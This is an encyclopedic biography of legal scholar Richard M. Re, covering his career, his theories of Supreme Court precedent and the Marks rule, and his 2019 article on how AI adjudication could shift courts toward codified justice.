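# Richard M. Re, scholar of precedent and the Supreme Court who also writes on AI judging

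## Education, clerkships and university posts

Richard M. Re is an American legal scholar and a professor at Harvard Law School. He works mainly on constitutional law, the federal courts and criminal procedure, and much of his writing concerns how precedent constrains later decisions and how much room judges have in interpreting it. He has also published on artificial intelligence in the courts since 2019, when he and the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman wrote an article on AI systems that might decide cases. In a 2024 essay, he discusses judges who use AI to write their opinions. He took up his Harvard post on 1 July 2025, after posts at the law schools of UCLA and the University of Virginia (Harvard Law Today, 2025).

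### Harvard, Cambridge and Yale

Re studied social studies as an undergraduate at Harvard, where Frederick Schauer, a legal theorist with a long-standing interest in precedent, advised his thesis. Many years later, when the University of Virginia School of Law hired Re, Schauer was on its faculty. He recalled in the school's announcement that Re had walked into his office at Harvard Law School, asked him to supervise the thesis, and then come back weekly for most of the year wanting more to read. Re credits Schauer with shaping his ideas about jurisprudence, the theory of what law is and how judges should reason about it.

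A master's degree in political thought and intellectual history at Cambridge followed, and then law at Yale, where he graduated in 2008. He did well there. UCLA Law Magazine (2014) lists a prize for the best paper by a third-year student and two for the best paper on the Bill of Rights, along with a term as notes editor of the *Yale Law Journal*. (American law students edit most of the country's leading law journals.)

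### The clerkships, and what a law clerk does

Re then clerked for Brett Kavanaugh, at that time a judge on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit and since 2018 a Supreme Court justice. He next clerked for Justice Anthony Kennedy of the Supreme Court, whose vote often decided the Court's closest cases. *Supreme Court Clerk Hiring Watch* (2010), from the legal news site Above the Law, named Re among Kennedy's four clerks for October Term 2010, which ran from that October into the following summer. Each sitting justice had four clerks, 36 in all, according to Harvard Law School's *Eleven Harvard Law grads are U.S. Supreme Court clerks for 2010-2011* (2010).

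A law clerk is a judge's personal legal assistant, typically a recent graduate from near the top of the class, who stays for about a year. Most Supreme Court clerks have already spent a year with a lower federal judge, as Re had.

The Supreme Court receives thousands of petitions a year from losing parties and accepts only a small fraction, so clerks read the petitions, summarize each dispute in a memorandum and recommend whether to take the case. Once the Court accepts a case, a clerk reads the written arguments, does further research and prepares the justice for oral argument, often by suggesting questions. After the argument, the justices meet without their clerks and vote.

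Next, one justice from the majority prepares an opinion explaining the decision. In many chambers, that justice tells a clerk what the opinion should say and the clerk writes the first draft, though some judges write their own. The justice revises the draft and circulates it to the other chambers, where other clerks read it and suggest changes. The clerk has no vote, and the opinion appears only under the judge's name.

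American courts have long accepted judges signing opinions that their law clerks drafted. Re's 2024 essay compares that practice with judges using AI to draft opinions. Anyone who objects to the use of AI has to explain how it differs from having a clerk write the draft.

Re told Virginia that his two clerkships left him interested in how courts work and how judges use discretion, meaning their freedom to choose when the law allows more than one answer.

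### Practice and the move to UCLA

Between Yale and his first teaching post, Re also practiced law for the government and at a private firm. He joined the U.S. Department of Justice through its Honors Program for early-career lawyers and worked in the Criminal Appellate Section. The section's cases raised many questions about digital searches, such as when the police may go through a phone or a computer. "That kind of directed me to tech issues as a professor," he told the University of Virginia School of Law. So his interest in technology began with criminal procedure, well before anyone used chatbots to draft judicial opinions. At Jones Day, a large law firm, he worked on regulatory, constitutional and employee-benefits litigation in the Washington office's Issues and Appeals section.

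He joined UCLA School of Law as an assistant professor in fall 2014. The recent articles that UCLA Law Magazine listed on his arrival were about public law, not AI. They covered when courts should throw out evidence that police obtained unlawfully, who may sue, how far judges should defer to government agencies, and whether states may take the vote away from people with criminal convictions.

At UCLA, Re helped direct the Program on Understanding Law, Science and Evidence (PULSE). Jennifer Mnookin, a specialist in scientific and expert evidence who later became UCLA's law dean, had founded the program. Re studied the use of AI in judicial decision-making there, and his 2019 article with Solow-Niederman dates from those years. The graduating class of 2017 chose him as Professor of the Year.

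### Virginia, and a course on referees

Re moved to the University of Virginia School of Law in 2020, where he expected to teach Criminal Procedure and Federal Courts, a course on which disputes the federal courts may hear and what they may do about them. At Virginia he was the Joel B. Piassick Research Professor of Law by the spring of 2023, and the Elizabeth D. and Richard A. Merrill Professor of Law before he left for Harvard.

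In the fall of 2022, Re taught Sports and Games at Virginia, a course that used sports to teach law. He built it on *The Jurisprudence of Sport*, a casebook by the law professors Mitchell Berman and Richard Friedman. According to UVA Lawyer's *Faculty News* (2023), students discussed "make-up calls", in which a referee favors the side that an earlier mistake hurt, and "swallowing the whistle", or letting fouls go when a call might decide the game. Re said that people shed many of their preconceptions about courts when they consider referees instead of judges. He admitted that they pick up new ones about sports, but still found the comparison useful.

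One class discussed a January 2019 playoff game between the New Orleans Saints and the Los Angeles Rams. With the score tied and less than two minutes left, a Rams defender knocked down a Saints receiver before the ball arrived, and the officials didn't call a penalty. The Rams won in overtime. After a public outcry, the National Football League allowed video review of such calls the next season, then abandoned the experiment as a failure after one year.

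A student connected the episode with *Rucho v. Common Cause*, a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts cannot hear complaints about partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party. Re thought the parallel was exact. In both settings, the worry is that whoever steps in once will have no principled stopping point. The replay experiment also resembles, on a small scale, a central choice in the 2019 article on AI judges, between trusting an official's judgment in the individual case and relying on a standardized procedure.

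Virginia's class of 2024 heard Re give the charge, a formal address to graduating students.

### Return to Harvard

Re was the Ropes and Gray Visiting Professor of Law at Harvard in the 2024–25 academic year and received the school's Charles Fried Award while there. His permanent appointment followed in July 2025. In the school's announcement, the dean, John Goldberg, said that Re's work "manages to advance academic inquiry while also being useful to the courts" (Harvard Law School, 2025). There is some outside evidence of that usefulness, since the Supreme Court justices discussed one of his briefs while hearing a case in 2018.

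He also writes for general readers on the Divided Argument Substack and on his own blog, *Re's Judicata*. The blog's name is a pun on *res judicata*, the doctrine that parties may not relitigate a matter a court has already decided. His Harvard Law School faculty profile lists five recent publications, all from 2026, on the Supreme Court, the right to sue and the independence of the Federal Reserve. None has AI in its title, which suggests that AI remains a second subject for him, alongside his steady output on the Court.

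### How an American appellate decision is built

In his work on both AI and precedent, Re assumes some knowledge of what an appellate court produces. A case normally starts in a trial court, where a judge or jury settles the facts. The losing side may appeal. Appellate judges examine whether the trial court got the law right, without hearing witnesses. In the federal system, three judges of a court of appeals usually do this first, and the nine justices of the Supreme Court may then choose to take the case.

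The appellate court's *result*, or judgment, settles who wins. The court affirms the decision below, reverses it, or sends the case back for more work, and a bare majority is enough. The *opinion* is the written explanation. If a majority joins one opinion, it becomes the opinion of the court.

Judges who want to say something different write separately. A judge who voted for the same result as the majority writes a *concurrence*, either to add a point while agreeing with the majority's reasons or to reject those reasons. A judge who would have decided the case the other way writes a *dissent*. Dissents do not make law, though later judges may come to agree with them.

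The *holding* is the part of a decision that serves as a rule for later cases. Roughly, it is the legal proposition the court needed to reach its result. The other remarks are called *dicta*, which later courts may find persuasive but need not follow. Decisions don't mark which part is the holding, and much of what lawyers argue about is how broadly to state it.

In a hypothetical case, the police arrest a man, handcuff him and search his phone without a warrant. He challenges the search and wins. The court may have held that the police always need a warrant to search a phone, or only that they need one when the owner is in custody and can no longer erase anything. If a majority joined an opinion that is clear about which, later judges have a good start on working out the holding.

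Now suppose that the man won in the Supreme Court by five votes to four, but the five disagreed about why. Four of them would always require a warrant, while the fifth would require one only when the owner is in custody. No set of reasons has five votes. Under the *Marks* rule, named after a 1977 case, the Court's holding is then the narrowest grounds offered by the justices who supported the result. Here that is the fifth justice's view, so the police need a warrant when the owner is in custody.

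The *Marks* rule has a sensible basis, because whenever the fifth justice would require a warrant, the other four would too, so five justices agree on that much. But if the fifth justice had ruled for the man because the police broke a statute about storing seized property, neither view would include the other, and it would be hard to say which ground was "narrower". Even in the simpler case, lower courts end up following a position that one justice took and eight did not. Re criticized the *Marks* rule in his brief in the 2018 case *Hughes v. United States*.

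### How far precedent binds

A *precedent* is a past court decision that later courts follow or must take into account. The strength of this duty depends on the later court's place in the court system.

Every lower federal judge must follow the Supreme Court's holdings, even those the judge thinks are mistaken, and state judges must do so on questions of federal law. Only the Supreme Court may overrule its own decisions. A federal court of appeals binds the federal trial courts in its region but not the other courts of appeals, so a federal statute can mean one thing in Texas and another in California until the Supreme Court takes up the question. A trial judge's ruling binds no other judge.

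Even a strict duty to follow precedent leaves lower courts some discretion in practice. They can *distinguish* a precedent by finding that the new case differs from the old one in a way that matters. A judge who dislikes the ruling in the phone case might decide that it does not cover a tablet, or a phone whose owner has run away. In a prize-winning 2016 article, Re questioned the common assumption that lower courts must apply the best reading of what the Supreme Court wrote.

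Courts have more freedom with their own past decisions, though the amount varies. In the federal courts of appeals, a three-judge panel generally has to follow earlier panels of the same court unless the full court or the Supreme Court has since changed the law. The Supreme Court follows a looser principle, *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by what has been decided. The justices presume that an earlier decision stands and usually look for some reason to abandon it beyond their belief that it was wrong, such as evidence that it has proved unworkable or that few people have arranged their affairs around it.

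The Supreme Court's abortion cases show it both following and overruling precedent. The Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973). In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), it kept the core of that right, partly out of respect for precedent, but changed the test for restrictions. It overruled both decisions in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). No higher court could correct the justices in 1992 or 2022, so they decided for themselves how much weight to give the Court's past decisions.

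## His work on precedent, interpretation and the Supreme Court, 2014 to 2026

The Supreme Court seldom overrules a precedent as openly as it overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs*. More often, the justices leave the precedent standing but deliberately read it as covering fewer cases than the best reading would. In *Narrowing Precedent in the Supreme Court*, Re (2014) calls this practice narrowing and mostly defends it.

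### Narrowing at the Supreme Court

Re separates narrowing from related ways of treating precedent by asking whether the best reading of the earlier decision covers the new case and whether the court applies that decision.

| | Best reading covers the new case | Best reading does not cover it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court applies the precedent | Following | Extending |
| Court does not apply it | Narrowing | Distinguishing |

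The table omits overruling because a court that overrules a precedent abandons it. A narrowed precedent still applies, but to fewer cases, and a later court can broaden it again.

A judge who sincerely thinks the hypothetical phone ruling never covered tablets distinguishes it, while a judge who thinks its best reading does cover them, but lets the police search a tablet anyway, narrows it. The two might write nearly identical opinions, which is one reason narrowing looks suspicious.

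Re finds a real instance in the 2012 challenge to the Affordable Care Act, *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*. The strongest precedent for the law was *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), in which the Court let Congress regulate wheat that a farmer grew and consumed on his own farm. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the farmer had at least been active in producing wheat, unlike people who simply didn't buy health insurance. Re points out that Roberts quoted nothing from *Wickard* to show that the farmer's activity had mattered, and that nothing in the opinion indicated it had. Roberts drew this limit on *Wickard* from his own view of the Constitution, and the precedent was just unclear enough to allow it.

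Re thinks it is often acceptable for a court to narrow a precedent it considers mistaken, as long as the court has the power to overrule that precedent, its reading is reasonable, and the result fits the surrounding law. This test is easier to meet than the one for overruling, and he defends the difference on practical grounds. Narrowing disrupts fewer plans made under the old rule, and it lets the justices try out a limit and change their minds easily. Similarly, when one reading of an ambiguous statute would make it unconstitutional, courts already look for another plausible reading.

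Barry Friedman, the law professor who wrote the leading criticism, calls the practice "stealth overruling". He complains that the justices discard precedents they dislike without admitting it, which keeps the public from noticing. Re replies that the public doesn't keep track of precedent. In *Montejo v. Louisiana* (2009), the Court openly overruled a decision on police questioning, and hardly anyone noticed. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Court overruled nothing, but Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg read her dissent aloud, describing what the ruling would do to victims of pay discrimination. Politicians campaigned on the issue, and Congress changed the law in 2009.

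This is a good answer on publicity, but Friedman also accuses the justices of dissembling, and an angry dissent doesn't make the majority's opinion honest. Re says the Court need only acknowledge that its reading is reasonable but perhaps not the strongest, though he admits that justices may resist doing so for fear of looking weak. In *Precedent's Unfulfilled Promise*, an interview with Judicature, he said he was less sure than the critics "that the justices are up to no good". Scholars still disagree about stealth overruling. *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts* cites Friedman and Re alongside Rachel Bayefsky, who argued in 2024 that the practice can benefit courts as institutions.

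A friendly reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that recommends new legal scholarship, raises a harder problem. In *Flast v. Cohen* (1968), the Court let taxpayers challenge some government spending that supported religion. This was an exception to *standing*, the requirement that people who sue in federal court have a concrete personal stake in the dispute. Many readers expected the exception to grow, but the Court confined it to certain constitutional limits on spending, then to religion cases about particular acts of Congress, and finally refused to apply it to tax credits. The reviewer finds it natural to say the Court partially overruled *Flast*.

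If that is right, Re needs to explain why several small overrulings should face an easier test than one big one. His best answer is probably that the Court could still have reversed course after any of them, although by the end little of *Flast* was left to restore.

### When lower courts narrow

Re mostly left lower courts out of his 2014 essay, but he briefly raised two concerns about letting them narrow Supreme Court precedent. Different courts would narrow the same ruling differently, making federal law vary from place to place, and they would start almost as soon as the Supreme Court had ruled. In *Narrowing Supreme Court Precedent from Below*, Re (2016) nonetheless concludes that lower courts may usually narrow a precedent if their reading is reasonable.

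Re's account depends mostly on whether the Supreme Court's ruling is ambiguous. In his view, a lower court must follow a clear ruling. He treats an unclear one as a kind of delegation, which leaves lower judges free to lean toward their own view of the underlying law. He explained the idea to a wider readership in *When lower courts don't follow Supreme Court precedent*, on SCOTUSblog, using phone searches as an example. A 1973 decision let the police search people they had lawfully arrested. When smartphones appeared decades later, some lower courts declined to apply the rule to them, although the 1973 Court had meant it to be categorical. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone searches and criticized judges who had applied the 1973 rule mechanically.

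*Riley* shows lower courts' narrow reading of precedent in a better light than the cases that followed *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). In *Boumediene*, the Supreme Court held that foreign prisoners at Guantanamo Bay could ask a federal court to review their detention. Most of the follow-up cases went to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, where several judges said *Boumediene* was wrong and read it narrowly. The law professor Janet Cooper Alexander argued that the D.C. Circuit had "effectively overruled" it.

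Re calls this perhaps the most troubling example of narrowing from below. He says that whether the judges acted properly depends on what lower courts owe the Supreme Court. They may have been right if their job is to predict what the justices would do, since the justices never stepped in, but they were wrong if they must treat a ruling as authoritative even when they think it mistaken. Ambiguity let some judges update the 1973 rule and others narrow a ruling they disliked, and Re's test doesn't clearly distinguish the two.

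He also proposes that lower courts use the Supreme Court's informal "signals" to resolve ambiguity. A signal might be an order pausing a lower court's judgment or a refusal to hear a group of appeals. Re would generally have judges rely only on deliberate signals from a majority, because they are otherwise easy to misread. Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised a similar concern in *Zubik v. Burwell* (2016), a dispute over contraception coverage. She wrote separately, joined by Justice Ginsburg, partly to warn lower courts against treating the Court's orders in the case as signals.

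### *Freeman*, *Hughes* and the *Marks* rule

Lower courts face a different difficulty when the Supreme Court issues no majority opinion, because they must then look for the narrowest grounds for the decision under the *Marks* rule. That search can produce odd results, as it did with *Freeman v. United States* (2011).

Freeman had pleaded guilty to a drug offense under an agreement that fixed his prison term. The Sentencing Commission later lowered the range of prison terms that the federal sentencing guidelines recommended for his crime. A statute lets a judge shorten a sentence that was "based on" a range the Commission has since lowered. The justices disagreed about whether a sentence like Freeman's was based on the guidelines or on the agreement.

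| Opinion in *Freeman* | Votes | When a prisoner with such an agreement may seek a shorter sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Kennedy | 4 | Usually, because the judge consults the guidelines before accepting the agreement |
| Justice Sotomayor | 1 | Only if the agreement itself uses a guideline range to set the term |
| Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting | 4 | Never |

Freeman won by five votes to four. A later prisoner whose agreement fixed a term of 180 months and mentioned no range would lose, because Sotomayor would side with the four dissenters against Kennedy's four votes. If his agreement used a range, he would win, again by five to four. Both outcomes follow Sotomayor's opinion, and most lower courts treated it as the law. Yet the other justices had rejected it as "erroneous" and "arbitrary", as the law professor Marin Levy recounts in a 2018 review of Re's work for Jotwell.

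The D.C. and Ninth Circuits decided instead that *Freeman* had set no precedent beyond its result. Levy describes three readings of the *Marks* rule that help explain the confusion. A court can look for an opinion whose results the other justices on the winning side would always accept. It can adopt the view of the justice in the middle, or it can count how all nine justices, including the dissenters, would vote on the new facts, as in the example of the 180-month term.

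Erik Hughes had agreed to such a term, with no mention of a range, and the lower courts turned him down, relying on Sotomayor's opinion. His appeal to the Supreme Court raised the sentencing question and the meaning of the *Marks* rule. Re filed his own brief and, in the weeks before the argument, discussed the rule's problems on the podcast Oral Argument, in the episode *Post-Marks-Regime World* (2018).

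In *Beyond the Marks Rule*, Re (2019) argues for replacing the *Marks* rule with one under which a Supreme Court decision sets a precedent only when at least five justices expressly support a single rule. Under that approach, *Freeman* would have settled only Freeman's own case, and other courts would have interpreted the statute for themselves.

The justices discussed the brief at oral argument, according to Harvard Law School. Re later cited Roberts's remarks there in *Precedent as Permission* (2021) as an example of the view that a precedent binds lower courts only as far as it helps them predict the outcome of an appeal. Anyone who holds that view has a reason to count the votes in *Freeman*, regardless of what the other eight justices thought of Sotomayor's opinion.

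In June 2018 the Court ruled for Hughes by six votes to three. Kennedy's majority opinion held that a sentence under such an agreement is usually based on the guidelines. Since a majority now agreed on a rule for these sentences, the Court saw no need to decide which reading of the *Marks* rule was correct or whether to keep the rule at all. Sotomayor still preferred her own position from *Freeman* but joined Kennedy's opinion for the sake of clear and stable law.

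Re wants justices to compromise, and he thinks the *Marks* rule discourages this because a justice who holds out alone may end up writing the law for everybody. He also surveyed how courts had used the rule and found that federal appeals courts only sometimes agreed on what a fractured decision meant.

Under his alternative, a trial judge in the divided version of the phone case could uphold a warrantless search even when the owner was in custody, although five justices were ready to reverse. Lower courts would be disregarding real information, and people in different parts of the country would get different answers until the Court assembled a majority. How much these drawbacks matter depends on how often the votes in a divided case show this clearly which result a majority would support. *Freeman* comes fairly close, and the courts of appeals still couldn't agree on how to treat it.

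### Precedent as a permission

By 2021 Re had moved to a more basic question, whether precedent needs to bind the Supreme Court at all. When lawyers call a precedent binding, they usually mean that a judge may lawfully rule as the earlier court did and may not lawfully rule otherwise. Re considers what would happen if the justices kept the permission but dropped the prohibition. A justice could always follow a past decision without further explanation, but would need support from some other source of law to depart from it.

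Re gives two reasons why judges would still use precedent on these terms. In routine cases, following an earlier decision saves effort and usually yields a tolerable answer. In controversial cases, it can shield them from criticism.

His main example of a shield is Roberts, who dissented in 2016 when the Court struck down Texas restrictions on abortion clinics. Four years later, in *June Medical v. Russo*, Roberts voted to strike down a similar Louisiana law, relying on the 2016 decision. In Re's account, precedent let Roberts disappoint his allies without telling them they were wrong about abortion. This is plausible, although a justice who felt bound by precedent might have voted the same way.

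Re took the idea partly from Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that courts may keep a debatable interpretation of the law but not a demonstrably wrong one. But under Re's model, a justice may follow even a plainly mistaken decision.

Critics will worry that optional precedent gives judges more room to do as they like, when precedent is supposed to limit their discretion. William Baude, a law professor at Chicago, had already made this argument in *Precedent and Discretion* (2020), with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito in mind.

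Re himself gives an uncomfortable example from Justice Thomas's opinions. In *June Medical*, Thomas called for overruling all of the Court's abortion-rights cases, though no party had asked for that. Days later, he wrote an opinion upholding a religious exemption from contraception coverage and did not address a constitutional problem with the underlying statute because no party had raised it.

Re answers that a binding rule may not work any better. No higher court can punish a justice who ignores precedent, and a rule strict enough to constrain the justices would also stop them from changing decisions that should change. He adds that the law already gives the justices plenty of open-ended discretion, including over which cases to hear.

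The point about enforcement is hard to rebut, but it shows only that a binding rule might fail. Under Re's model, a justice could pick and choose among precedents with less embarrassment, because the law would openly allow it.

He also describes a mixed version that may be easier to accept. The justices would generally have to follow precedent, and if strong reasons for overruling emerged, they could still lawfully follow it. Re worries that without that option, a justice who finds such reasons has no legal basis for following the precedent, and the debate returns to whether the old decision was right.

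### From the Court to the individual judge

*Personal Precedent at the Supreme Court* (Re, 2023) offers a theory of personal precedent, a judge's presumptive adherence to her own earlier views of the law. Because of this pressure, a justice who has attacked a precedent for years will have trouble relying on it to justify a decision. A University of Virginia article on the essay explains that a judge's earlier views can come from dissents, opinions she wrote on a lower court, academic work or confirmation hearings.

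*Dobbs* is Re's leading example of personal precedent. Thomas had publicly opposed *Roe* since 1992, when he joined the dissenters in *Casey*, and thirty years later he voted to overrule both decisions. Re argues that personal precedent both supports the Court's institutional precedent and limits it. A decision is secure while enough justices are committed to it, and becomes vulnerable when new justices arrive with commitments of their own.

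Before Re's essay appeared, the law professor Allison Orr Larsen had criticized a very similar practice, "self stare decisis", in *Supreme Court Norms of Impersonality*. This is the habit of repeating a dissenting view each time the issue returns. If every justice does this, a ruling never quite settles the issue. Larsen prefers norms that have the justices act as a "we".

Re partly agrees, since he wants the justices to create less personal precedent, but he regards much of it as inevitable and often useful. He has a point, because a justice with a known record is at least predictable, though that predictability does little for a litigant who wants the Court to stand by its last decision.

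Re goes much further in *A Law Unto Oneself* (2024). In one of his examples, from a 2022 oral argument, the lawyer Paul Clement faced a skeptical question from Justice Thomas and conceded, "I wouldn't be making this argument in this case to you". Clement then offered Thomas a different argument for the same result, based on Thomas's own opinions. Re thinks Clement was arguing about the law, specifically the law for Justice Thomas, though most people would call this good advocacy.

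He calls the theory *personal positivism*. It holds that each judge's publicly known rules of decision are law for that judge, and part of the law of the whole system. Legal positivists hold that what counts as law depends on social facts, such as what officials do and accept, and need not depend on what is morally right. The standard version comes from the British philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who looked for practices that officials share. Re objects that judges share very little in the hardest American cases, so Hart's approach would leave almost no law there and nearly unlimited discretion. But lawyers don't behave as if there were so little law in those cases. When Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ginsburg in 2020, they understood at once that some arguments had become stronger and others weaker.

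Re's focus has shifted a long way since 2014, when he asked in the narrowing essay what the Court may do with its own decisions. In the 2023 essay, he described each justice's own record as a source of commitment that competes with those decisions, and by 2024 he was treating that record as law in its own right.

Re's view may only rename the problem. In a dissent that Re quotes, Sotomayor warned of suspicions that legal principles now come from the "proclivities of individuals" on the Court. If Re is right, two justices who follow contradictory rules are both applying the law, though people generally want law to settle such conflicts. A justice who sticks faithfully to an eccentric rule of her own would also be applying the law.

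Re acknowledges a problem, but he describes it as too much law that is too fragmented, while others see only politics. He also allows that Hart's theory may work better in a country whose judges mostly agree. That makes personal positivism easier to accept as a description of today's Supreme Court. His claim that it also works as a general theory of law is harder to establish.

The theory has a direct consequence for originalism, the view that the Constitution's original meaning should govern today. Baude and Stephen Sachs have argued, on Hart's terms, that originalism already is the law of the United States. Re thinks their argument starts in the wrong place. Looking at judges one by one, he finds originalists, judges who use other methods, and originalists who also treat specific commitments as fixed. On his view, originalism is an important part of American law, alongside much else.

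Re would prefer legal rules designed for judges who disagree, including permissions that make it easier for them to compromise. He doesn't ask the justices to give up their methods.

### Standing, the Federal Reserve and Justice Scalia

Re has also commented on matters before the Court. His Harvard Law School profile lists *Defending the Fed: agency independence in three dimensions*, from January 2026, the month the Court heard argument over President Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates, and its independence depends largely on limits on the president's power to fire its governors. In March, Re published *Justice Scalia's uncertain legacy*, about Antonin Scalia, the Court's best-known advocate of originalism until his death in 2016.

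Re has long written about standing. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court ruled for a web designer who didn't want to make websites for same-sex weddings, although Colorado had not yet taken action against her. Many critics said there was no real dispute to decide. Re disagreed in a series of posts for Reason, arguing that the Court had ample reason to find a credible threat of enforcement, which is enough for standing under existing case law.

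Liberals had long favored wider access to the courts, and conservative justices had done the most to narrow *Flast*. Re wondered whether the complaints now meant that the legal left was becoming the stricter side on access, and he suggested that both sides were already changing position.

In February 2026 he wrote about *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections*, in which the Court had just held that a congressional candidate could challenge the counting of mail ballots that arrive after election day. A longer article with Yoav Paz-Priel, *The Standing Realignment*, is due to appear in the *Supreme Court Review*.

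## The UCLA project on AI and the 2019 article on AI judges

Re was already helping to run a research project on AI when he filed his brief in *Hughes*. The project began in May 2017, when the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker whose main funders are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, recommended a gift of $1,536,222 to UCLA School of Law. Re would lead the work with Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, they planned to hire two fellows for three years to do research, publish papers and hold workshops on governing advanced AI. Open Philanthropy put the gift in its category for potential risks from advanced AI, which also included its grants for technical safety research.

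### From the grant to AI PULSE

Re doesn't seem to have published an account of why he took up AI. The closest is a comment in UCLA Law's *The Science of Solid Policy*, given when UCLA announced the grant. He calls the project "a tremendous opportunity to engage students and scholars in unexamined questions" and mentions the connections between law and new technologies, but most professors would say something similar about a large grant. His Justice Department cases on digital searches explain a general interest in technology, but not in AI judges. His writing about judges' freedom may have led him to wonder about replacing judges, though that is only a guess.

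The grant paid for AI PULSE, a project within UCLA's existing program on law, science and evidence. The program held a workshop on AI in 2018. In March 2019 it launched a website with eight pieces from the workshop, on subjects from economic equality to national security (UCLA Law, 2019).

*Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, by Parson, Re, Alicia Solow-Niederman and Elana Zeide, introduced the collection in February 2019. They observed that most writing on AI's effects dealt with either immediate problems, such as biased algorithms and threats to privacy, or existential risk, the possibility that extremely advanced AI might threaten human survival. They thought both worth studying, but chose to focus on the neglected issues in between because so much good work was already under way on both.

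In this middle range, people would still largely control AI, but it would operate on a scale that changed the nature of what it did. It might take power away from the people who now make a decision, or change their aims. The introduction lists several possibilities, including AI that takes over some of the state's decisions, such as judicial ones. A judge consulting a risk score is a near-term matter, while a program that decided every bail hearing in a state would belong to the middle range, even if each of its decisions looked like a judge's.

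The introduction also describes a dilemma familiar from earlier technologies. At first, people know too little about a technology's effects to control them well. By the time the effects are clear, many people have a stake in leaving the technology alone.

### How AI could change what people want from courts

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) examine this problem in AI adjudication, the use of AI to assist, guide or replace human judges in deciding cases.

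Lawyers often picture a new technology arriving first and the law then adjusting to protect values people already hold. The article calls this *Rule Updating*. *Riley*, the phone-search case, fits the description fairly well, since a phone holds far more private information than a pocket does.

Re and Solow-Niederman think that technology can also change the values themselves, a process they call *Value Updating*. When a technology makes some goals easier to reach, people come to care more about those goals and so want more of the technology. A court that buys software to clear a backlog might eventually see speed as a large part of justice.

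They apply the idea to two ways of judging. Equitable justice relies on discretionary moral judgment in the individual case, as when a judge gives a remorseful thief a lighter sentence. Codified justice puts standardized rules and procedures above discretion. Examples include the sentencing guidelines in *Freeman* and the tables that officials use to decide disability claims. Real courts mix the two, and Re and Solow-Niederman see merit in both, since discretion leaves room for prejudice as well as mercy.

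AI favors codified justice largely because of cost. Equitable justice takes a lot of expensive human attention, while software that applies a standardized procedure can decide an enormous number of cases almost at once, with very little cost for each extra case. It also treats similar cases alike, or appears to, and so looks impartial. Companies that sell the software have a reason to advertise the failings of human judges, many of which are real. As people get used to quick, uniform decisions, they may start to find discretion slow and arbitrary, which makes it easier to sell more of the software.

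### The costs they foresee

Re and Solow-Niederman expect this shift to make justice more incomprehensible, data-based, disillusioning and alienating.

A system that learned its rules from data may not be able to explain a decision in terms that a litigant, or even an expert, can follow. Neither the losing party nor the public can then tell whether the decision was a good one. An AI judge could easily give the losing party some response without explaining its decision. One of the article's imaginary AI judges plays a Rolling Stones song, which offers no reasoning that a higher court could check.

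They use *datafication* to mean a growing reliance on whatever data can capture. Arrest records reflect past policing, including its racial bias, and a program that learns from them may repeat the bias while looking scientific. Anyone who objects has to prove that the data are flawed, which takes expertise. Things that are hard to record, such as a defendant's sincerity or remorse, may no longer affect the decision.

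The program may also fail to change with the times. Human judges have new experiences, and new judges eventually replace them. Re and Solow-Niederman point out that the Supreme Court seemed to change its outlook right after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again after the public learned of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. With an AI judge, someone would have to decide that such an event mattered and then code that decision. Re's later work on personal precedent suggests that turnover among judges may matter more than changes of mind, as it did in *Dobbs*.

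The law could change to suit AI. Suppose that AI can decide most of a criminal case accurately from measurable facts, but the law counts a killing as murder only if the killer had a "malignant heart". Defendants keep insisting on this moral requirement, which only a human can apply. Before long, relying on a human seems slow and expensive. A legislature could then remove the moral element and redefine murder in terms AI can measure.

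This is the article's best example because ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the problem. The program would score very well at applying the law of murder, since the legislature had rewritten that law to fit the program. But AI would be speeding up an older trend. Re and Solow-Niederman acknowledge that American law had already cut back mercy in sentencing and the jury's power to acquit against the law, for the sake of codified justice.

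Disillusionment would come from comparing human judges with machines. If AI looks consistent, people may notice how often human judges are biased or careless, and a convicted person may wonder whether human error was to blame. Legislatures might trust judges with less, and talented people might lose interest in becoming judges. In the most pessimistic version, human judges end up providing technical support for the software. Re and Solow-Niederman allow that some disillusionment would be healthy, since robes and long opinions may be hiding defects.

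*"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof 2019), an essay by University of Richmond law professor Rebecca Crootof on courts that combine human judges with AI, cites some early evidence on how people react to automated decisions. A study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI had to do with it. The effect disappeared if there was human oversight or if people received notice. So the public wasn't yet ready to prefer machines, but a single study can't rule out a change of values over decades. The finding about oversight also suggests that AI could spread quite easily as long as a human stays nominally in charge.

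Alienation means that people stop taking part in the legal system and lose interest in it. Jury duty teaches citizens about the law and gives them a small share in governing, even though few people enjoy it. If software replaced juries, influence would pass to technical experts and the companies that employ them. The public could still debate how to program the software, much as it can now comment on proposed agency regulations. Re and Solow-Niederman doubt that this would work well, because few people submit such comments even now.

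### What courts and governments could do

Courts could begin with experiments, such as trying software in low-stakes cases with the parties' consent, or setting a date when its use ends unless someone renews it. But these experiments would decide real people's cases, and frequent changes would undermine the consistency that people expect from law.

Re and Solow-Niederman call building equity into the software "tempting but ineffective" on its own, whether programmers fix a present-day consensus in code or revise the code regularly. People may not accept a programmed exception as mercy, and they would struggle to agree on what to program. Programming in mercy also wouldn't stop lawyers and voters from caring less about it as they got used to standardized decisions.

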